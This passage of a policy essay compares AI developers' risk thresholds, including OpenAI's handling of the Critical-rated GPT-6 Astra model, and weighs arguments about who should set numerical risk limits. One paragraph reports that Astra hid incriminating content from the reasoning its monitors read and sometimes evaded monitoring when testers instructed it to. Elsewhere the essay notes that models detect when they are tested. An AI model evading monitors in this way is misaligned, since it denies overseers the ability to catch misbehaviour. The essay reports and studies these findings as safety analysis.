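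The reports do reveal failures that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It also revised its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

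Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out information an expert would need to judge the overall risk. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer may publish its disagreements but can't block a release. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

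### Absolute and marginal risk

The collective-action argument changes what a developer counts as its own risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack would be 1% without AI and 4% if one developer's new model were the only one available. The model's absolute risk is then 3 percentage points. But if rival models have already raised the chance to 5%, the new model might raise it only to 5.4%, a marginal risk of 0.4 points, since most attackers could have used a rival's model instead. A developer with a limit of 1 point could then release the model if it counted marginal risk but not if it counted absolute risk.

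Marginal risk is the better guide to what a single release will change, but it is a poor measure of how safe the public is, because the total risk in this example is already above 5% and several developers can each add a small amount. It is also harder for an outsider to check, since it depends on how dangerous rivals' models are as well.

Anthropic allows itself to use marginal risk under certain conditions. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

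When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a real check, because the chief executive can't go ahead alone. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major, but it has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret unclear passages. That officer is one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final.

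Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also aims to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

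Anthropic makes no firm commitment to delay when it is in a close race with less careful rivals. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Its firm commitment therefore covers the case in which a delay would put it at the least competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI kept its general requirement and wrote an exception. In its announcement of the current framework, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company said that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The line drew criticism, but the framework itself sets four conditions:

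1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards.
2. It must find that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

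Public acknowledgement would make it harder to lower safeguards quietly. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival gives less protection than it seems to, because the rival's safeguards may be weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still meet the requirement. The condition on overall risk would then have to prevent the change, but it is also less effective when the rival's safeguards are weak. If attackers can already get what they want from the rival, lowering OpenAI's safeguards may add little to the overall risk. OpenAI also makes all of these findings itself.

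Even in ordinary decisions, where the exception doesn't apply, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines in the main biological thresholds that mention one. OpenAI compares the help its model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares an advanced weapons team using its model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' latest models therefore don't affect whether a company's own model has crossed these thresholds, though they can influence what the company does about it.

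### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule for Critical models than for High ones. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The case of a model called Astra tested this rule in August 2026.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

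| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Made the two-week pause public, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
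| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

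Accounts differ on what caused the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, and that this was the company's first safety pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the Hugging Face break-in to secure its systems. On this later account, the best-known pause resulted more from the break-in than from the threshold.

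The threshold itself did change OpenAI's safeguards. After 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whereas earlier rules had covered only certain training and evaluations. It also encrypted stored copies of the model, restricted access to them, and paused work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company would be unlikely to commit that much computing power because of a document that had no influence.

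Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the company broke it, because some development continued for more than three weeks before OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. If it applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, there was nothing to halt, because the company announced that decision and the adequacy of its safeguards in the same document. The framework's wording better supports the later date, because the rule covers models that have reached the threshold. For a model that the company only forecasts will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards and "extreme caution", and OpenAI did add safeguards.

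This reading creates a loophole, because the framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical when a company "cannot rule out" that it is. The company can keep testing the model while it builds safeguards, and declare it Critical once the safeguards are ready. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed the finding on purpose, and OpenAI says it used the time to gather more evidence.

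OpenAI could also have interpreted the threshold more leniently than it did. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to rate the model below Critical could have cited these results.

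To release Astra, OpenAI also had to judge that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that gave models a difficult task and an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Four private firms searched for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it then addressed.

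OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm occurs.

The public summary of the safeguards does not translate these results into a probability of severe harm. A refusal rate of 91.5% on deliberately difficult requests may be excellent or inadequate, depending on how many capable attackers try, how often they can retry, and what the other safeguards catch. OpenAI's internal report has more detail, some of which would help attackers if published. An overall estimate of the remaining risk would help them much less, and it would show outsiders how much risk OpenAI had accepted.

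OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members, can decide without them, and can accept any residual risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts tested Astra, but the framework gives them no veto.

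The standard itself was unfinished. The 2025 framework describes safeguards in detail only for High models, and OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it said it would revise the framework, but it released Astra 16 days later under the 2025 definitions. *Path to Astra* states that the safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But "robustly", like "sufficiently minimize", does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

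Outsiders mostly welcomed the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and said developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought the effort was legitimate, but said its duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

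Anthropic reached a different conclusion that week, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. The companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. Since neither had published a numerical limit, outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

### One hazard in two policies

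Biological weapons are a good subject for comparing thresholds, because both companies have tracked them for years and describe the danger in similar terms. Each company has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one mainly for new weapons.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
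| Lower threshold: what the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons, and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create known threats |
| Higher threshold: who gets help | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone |
| Higher threshold: what the model does | Stands in for the specialist from design to use | Enables a dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a new or regulated one by itself |
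| Scale of harm at the higher threshold | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to the most dangerous class of agents on a US government list, with possibly millions of deaths |
| What the company must do there | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards |

The lower thresholds are similar. Both concern people with modest training, and both companies respond with filters, monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic's wording is somewhat narrower because it includes using the weapon as well as making it. A model that could help a student grow a pathogen but not spread it might reach OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

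The higher thresholds differ more. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated virus with no human involvement. The model would reach OpenAI's Critical level, which covers regulated as well as new threats, but not Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, although it would almost certainly pass Anthropic's lower threshold. OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified suitable safeguards, while Anthropic could continue with its ASL-3 protections.

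The companies also respond differently to a model that both would place at the higher level. Anthropic recommends that the industry make such a model safe even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much stronger security against theft. Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such weapons. OpenAI's halt rule is stricter as written, though the Astra case suggests that a company can satisfy it while continuing development.

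The wording of thresholds also changes. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new text better matched the threat it was worried about. Developers should be able to correct a poor definition as they learn more about a danger, but anyone comparing two of a developer's models has to check that both were judged by the same definition.

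Similarly worded thresholds can also have different cut-offs. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached the lower biological threshold. Astra answered 56% of questions correctly on a test of virology problems, above the cut-off of 31%, which OpenAI based on the score of a strong human expert. It scored 41% on a test of published laboratory procedures, below the cut-off of 54%. It passed the other two tests, one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

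OpenAI used four tests for the higher threshold, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all of them. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function, as a stand-in for the ability to design dangerous biological agents. Higher scores mean more accurate predictions, and Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI says such cut-offs are difficult to set. It chose 0.60 through internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more.

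## Whether a common threshold can be written

OpenAI had full access to Astra and still found its biological cut-offs hard to set, so a standards body that writes for every developer might reasonably decline to try. The practical argument for deferral starts from this kind of difficulty:

1. How much risk is acceptable depends on what a system is for and how much good it does.
2. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to compare them with a number.
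3. A fixed number would soon be out of date, or companies would find ways around it.
4. A general framework should therefore leave the number out.

NIST relies mostly on the point about context, while AI companies more often cite the difficulty of measuring risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's remark that "the science of AI risk assessment is still developing". The paper agrees, but still calls for the company to publish the risk tolerance it uses now, because it "nonetheless will operate with one". Any company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it never wrote that level down.

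### Limits that cover many uses

Regulators in other industries have written limits for very different activities. HSE oversees farms, quarries and chemical works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors of several designs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners from regional jets to the largest long-haul aircraft.

| Regulator | What the number covers | Number | How a company shows that it complies |
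|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | A worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year | It satisfies HSE that it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable; major chemical sites submit a safety report |
| HSE | The risk of death to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | As for workers |
| NRC | The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby | 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents | The operator models possible accidents and compares the results with simpler targets, such as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core |
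| FAA | Each failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | The manufacturer calculates the probability of each failure and justifies its data and assumptions |

HSE limits the risk to a person, whatever machine causes it. Workers in a quarry and in a chemical plant have the same limit, and it would still apply if either employer let an AI system drive its vehicles. Below the limit, the employer has to keep looking for reasonable improvements, and there the use and its benefits matter. HSE received more than 150 responses when it consulted on extending this approach beyond nuclear power, and by its own account nobody named an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. Earlier, though, when other industries first borrowed its approach to nuclear risk, HSE had warned that this did not mean precisely the same limits suited all of them.

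The FAA deals with variety by grading failures according to the harm they do. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online comparison of limits in many fields, gives the scale. A minor failure, which only inconveniences people, may happen as often as once in 1,000 flight hours. A hazardous one, which could kill a few people, has to be rarer than once in 10 million. A framework for AI triage could likewise allow more delays for broken wrists than for strokes, and setting those limits would require no knowledge of the hospital.

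The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall target among possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. About 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

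HSE also proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at almost the same number of casualties, although it includes serious injuries. The lax developer in the earlier example estimated a 4% chance of such an event within a year, which is 200 times HSE's limit. HSE's figure was meant for a fixed site with neighbours, so it doesn't transfer directly to a model with users all over the world, but it shows that a public body can set a numerical limit on the risk of an event this size.

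In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. The agencies don't all agree. France's limit for reactor failure, for example, is ten times stricter than the American one.

Behrens and Özcan also overstate the American figure by describing it as a requirement. According to the NRC, its commissioners told their staff in a decision on the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A reactor that misses one isn't automatically breaking the law. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a proposed rule that would require a comprehensive measure of risk for advanced reactors, and calls this a departure from earlier practice.

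These numbers are old but still in use. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large stocks of dangerous substances, still cites the 2001 document as the statement of HSE's approach. The FAA kept its target when it revised its guidance in 2024 as *AC 25.1309-1B*. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. In July 2026 it proposed new rules on radiation doses under a headline that included the words "Reaffirms Current Safety Standards" (NRC, 2026). Those rules are separate from the goals for accidents, but they could change how the agency estimates harm, because the NRC is reconsidering the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

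Differences in context rule out a single number for all AI systems, but a common threshold could still vary with the harm, or set a maximum and let adopters choose their own level below it. The argument from context is strongest for NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which have to suit both a bakery and a carmaker, and much weaker for the EU code, which covers a few companies that make similar products.

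### What engineers can count

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that almost never happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces their method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. The study's analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities.

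Suppose a reactor overheats only if both of its cooling pumps fail. If each pump fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. Nobody could watch enough reactors to check that figure directly, but engineers can test thousands of pumps. They also have to look for anything that could stop both at once, such as a shared power supply.

This works because pumps have a record of failures, the design stays the same long enough for the record to remain relevant, and tests can confirm the model of each part. It can also work for new technology. European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. Air taxis have little service history, but engineers can test their motors and batteries.

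AI developers have much less to base a risk estimate on. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, errors in its answers can go unnoticed, and its developer may replace it within months. The risk of misuse also depends on whether people decide to attack and how they adapt to the safeguards. Attackers publish little about their methods and even less about their failures. According to Jackson and colleagues, it is also getting harder to establish a baseline of what attackers could do without AI.

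Small errors in the estimate for each step of such a chain can greatly change the result. If an attack has ten steps and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, it succeeds about once in 9. An analyst who is unsure whether the right figure is 50% or 80% is therefore unsure of the result by a factor of about 100. The steps may also depend on one another, since a better model can help with all of them. The number of pairs that might be linked rises from 10 with five steps to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, which analysts can rarely justify.

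The hospitals can count missed patients, so none of this applies to them. The measurement problem arises mainly with rare disasters involving general-purpose models, and many of the systems that NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 cover don't have it.

### Estimates of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have nevertheless produced numbers for some of those disasters. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used past cases, interviews and forecasts to estimate the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group would deliberately cause an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, reviewed the report and gave their own figures. A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about any human-caused epidemic that kills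 100,000 people.

| Estimate | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Survey of experts, median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For Righetti and the reviewers, the last column assumes that AI greatly improves people's laboratory skills and planning, and that there are no new safeguards. The survey used its own assumptions about what AI could do.

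The central estimates are close to one another, and all of them rise five- to sevenfold. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's report and all the figures depend heavily on judgement. The top of Righetti's range with stronger AI is also more than 80 times the bottom. The range in expected deaths per year is 1,200 to 305,000.

Even so, Righetti concluded from the estimate that AI with these abilities would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, and that developers would probably need targeted safeguards. An estimate too rough to separate 0.5% from 1% can still show that doing nothing would be a mistake.

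Estimates can also improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The forecasts also moved much closer together, though some of that agreement may have come from seeing each other's answers. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which weakens the case for basing thresholds on expert opinion alone.

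Cyberattacks are more common than epidemics, so they should be easier to model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the frequency of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting damage, with and without AI. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage.

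In the other two, the expected damage fell, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how they produced the numbers. Nine of the 43 human experts they approached took part, and those nine covered only one kind of attack. For the other kinds, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts. Where both gave estimates, the increase in risk that the humans expected was sometimes more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when everyone has written "moderate".

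### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use risk thresholds despite such uncertainty. Under their proposal, a company first states how much risk would be too much. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. The company then uses this limit to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. In daily decisions it relies mainly on the capabilities, because it can test those more reliably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the proposal among recent attempts to give capability thresholds a stronger basis.

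Drug regulators already work in a similar way. According to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an international guideline on impurities that may cause cancer links an extra lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 to an intake of 1.5 micrograms a day. A manufacturer only has to measure micrograms, because someone else has already decided how much cancer risk is acceptable and worked out the dose.

With AI, the conversion is the weak point. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. On Righetti's central estimate, the abilities in question add 0.85 points, so safeguards would have to prevent about three-quarters of the increase. At the bottom of the range, the total chance is 0.15%, so the model would meet the limit without safeguards. At the top, safeguards would have to prevent about 98% of the increase. The company's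 choice of which part of the range to plan for therefore matters as much as the limit.

The proposal still improves on a capability threshold alone, because the company has to write down what the threshold is meant to achieve. If a later study shows that a capability is more dangerous than people thought, the company can see that it has to lower the threshold. Without a stated limit on risk, it could just as easily conclude that it now tolerates more risk.

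Later proposals have concentrated on the conversion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain. It recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the final estimate. The paper tries this out on phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

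They also found that companies' thresholds for cyberattacks rarely have a solid basis in specific threats. One of the few with numbers comes from Magic, which develops AI for programming. Its threshold covers models that make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws. This is more precise than "meaningful uplift", but is still a capability threshold.

The Berkeley researchers explicitly decline to propose a single definitive threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also leave the amounts in their example as X and Y, much as the EU code does in its own. These researchers seem to recognize that they can improve the estimate of *r* but have no special authority to choose *L*.

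### Numbers that age and numbers that people game

Thresholds based on tests go out of date. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models reach the top of the scale, that developers game the tests, and that models detect when they are being tested. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on the best AI systems of October 2025, less than a year before OpenAI released Astra.

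Limits on harm last much longer than test scores. Ziosi and colleagues trace the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure to a document from 1988, and aircraft have changed a great deal since. A limit on deaths doesn't mention the technology, so it doesn't need rewriting when a new model comes out. The American nuclear goal has aged a little, because people still use figures based on the accident and cancer rates of the 1980s. Even if those rates had doubled, the goal would be off by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason to keep test scores out of a standard that committees revise every few years, but a poor reason to leave out a limit on harm.

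Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines that companies use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their competitors' models and their own previous model. A limit based on the previous model can rise with each release. If a company allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, after ten models the risk could be 2.6 times what it was, even though every release passed. The NRC avoided this by comparing the risk from reactors with the risk from accidents outside the nuclear industry, so a more dangerous generation of reactors can't raise the limit.

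A more serious objection is that a company that can't change the limit has a reason to game its risk estimate instead. Suppose the limit is 0.5% a year and the company's analysts arrive at 0.7% by multiplying ten uncertain factors together. If they lower each factor by only 4%, the result falls to about 0.47%. Each change would be easy to defend, and no outsider could prove any of them wrong. Even *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which favours much stricter limits for AI than companies use today, warns against rules that ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

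Numerical limits can also be applied to decisions they weren't written for. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that companies widely use HSE's 2001 document to judge their own risks, even though HSE wrote its limits for its own decisions.

Deferral doesn't prevent gaming, however. A company that sets its own limit can raise it from 0.5% to 1% instead of adjusting ten factors. Deferral may help keep the estimate honest, since a company has less reason to hide a risk of 0.7% if nobody will stop it. But this helps only if the company publishes the figure, and Anthropic and OpenAI give their overall ratings in words. To guard against gaming, the FAA has manufacturers justify their assumptions, data and methods to the people who certify the aircraft. A fixed limit for AI would need the same kind of scrutiny, because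 otherwise it would mostly reward optimistic estimates.

### What follows from poor measurement

In the hospitals' rule, *r* ≤ *L*, the measurement problems all concern the risk, *r*. If nobody can estimate *r*, developers can't compare it with a limit *L* of their own any better than with someone else's. Poor measurement therefore counts equally against all numerical limits, including those developers set for themselves. The argument for leaving the limit to developers needs the further premise that they are the right ones to decide when the evidence is insufficient.

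Poor measurement is a good reason for caution, and a framework can allow for it by requiring the whole range of estimates to lie below the limit, as in the test of the AI symptom checker. A framework can also state the limit in words. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion appears only in the guidance. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that Britain's categories of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". A developer, a regulator or a standards committee could write either kind of rule, so the quality of the evidence doesn't show who should set the limit.

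For the very worst outcomes, a limit stated in words or set on probability alone may work better than the usual calculation of probability times severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that their models are safe, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Infinite severity multiplied by any probability above zero exceeds every finite limit, so the calculation would forbid any model with even the slightest chance of causing such a catastrophe. A limit on probability avoids this, but someone still has to decide what probability of human extinction is acceptable.

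A risk limit leaves room for argument only if it falls inside the range of reasonable estimates. Righetti's range for stronger AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so a model with that risk would clearly meet a limit of 20% and clearly exceed a limit of 0.01%. Defenders of deferral can reply that a limit inside the range constrains nobody, because nobody can test whether a model meets it. If one analyst puts a risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, and neither can prove the other wrong, a developer will cite the lower estimate and carry on.

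If the limit falls inside the range, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. With a limit of 0.5%, a regulator couldn't show that the risk is higher, and a developer couldn't show that it is lower. An untestable limit is therefore unenforceable if the regulator has the burden, and extremely strict if the developer does. Aircraft manufacturers have this burden and can meet it because they have decades of failure data. AI developers mostly couldn't, so the same rule would keep some harmless models off the market, and the public would lose any benefits they might have brought.

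## Who may accept a risk on behalf of others

Those who think adopters should set the level of acceptable risk also argue that technical bodies have no mandate to choose values for everyone. Whether a risk is acceptable, they argue, depends on values as well as facts, so technical bodies should leave the level open. Even a perfect count of the patients a triage model misses, for example, would not settle who may decide how many misses are acceptable.

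### The argument from mandate

The premise about values is sound. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) points out that people accept risks only as part of a course of action, such as driving home, along with everything else it brings. A risk that is acceptable in one activity may be horrifying in another. Fischhoff cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which surveyed the limits that various institutions used and found no fixed level acceptable in all cases. The agency thought it could matter whether people had chosen the risk, whether they received compensation and what the alternatives were. Engineers can gather facts about each of these, but they aren't trained to decide how much weight each deserves.

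The premise about authority is plausible too. NIST's staff and the members of standards committees are chosen for their expertise, and nobody elected them to decide how many pedestrians a delivery robot may injure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that he saw experts who go on to make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

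The adopter has no mandate to choose society's values either, and Starr's rule would exclude a developer's engineers just as it excludes NIST's. If NIST leaves out the number, the robot company has to pick one, even though pedestrians did not elect its board. It follows from the premises that somebody with authority should set the level, but not that the adopter has that authority.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because governments have not agreed on limits, AI companies have taken over life-and-death decisions that need democratic deliberation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised a similar concern about legitimacy when they asked for affected people to have a role under the EU's AI Act. Khlaaf and Myers West go too far in writing that technologists "exclusively" seek to set risk tolerances, since the companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted input from governments where appropriate.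 But those companies kept the final choice, so the main argument still holds.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% wanted third parties to set the thresholds. This is a weak argument for outside limits, because if experts should not choose values for society, they should not have a special say in who does.

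A better reply from defenders of deferral is that an adopter doesn't need to speak for society. In a free country, people and companies may act without a mandate unless the law forbids it. A restaurant, for example, can open without a public vote, even though some of its customers will eventually get food poisoning. On this view, the adopter only limits its own conduct, and legislators can step in if they dislike the result. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the adopter may expose other people to the risk without asking them.

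### Value judgements inside the measurements

A technical body that leaves the limit blank is still not neutral, because its methods of measurement also contain value judgements. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough before accepting one. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

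One objection is that scientists could report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, considers some criticism of Rudner justified, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they can't avoid value judgements in practice.

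A long dispute over dioxin, a pollutant, shows how much these judgements can matter. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a study published in 1978 in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats various doses for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the last evaluation, in which seven pathologists could not readily agree and decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation.

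A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to understate the danger, which may harm the public, while one who calls them all cancers will tend to overstate it, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh these consequences when the slide is ambiguous. Sample size raises the same issue. With 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer, which amounts to half a rat. A regulator who reads "no significant effect" as "safe" has therefore accepted the chance of an effect that size.

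AI tests have borderline cases too. On one biology test, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. This was cautious, because counting them as failures would have made the model look less dangerous, but it was still a judgment that understating the danger would be worse than overstating it.

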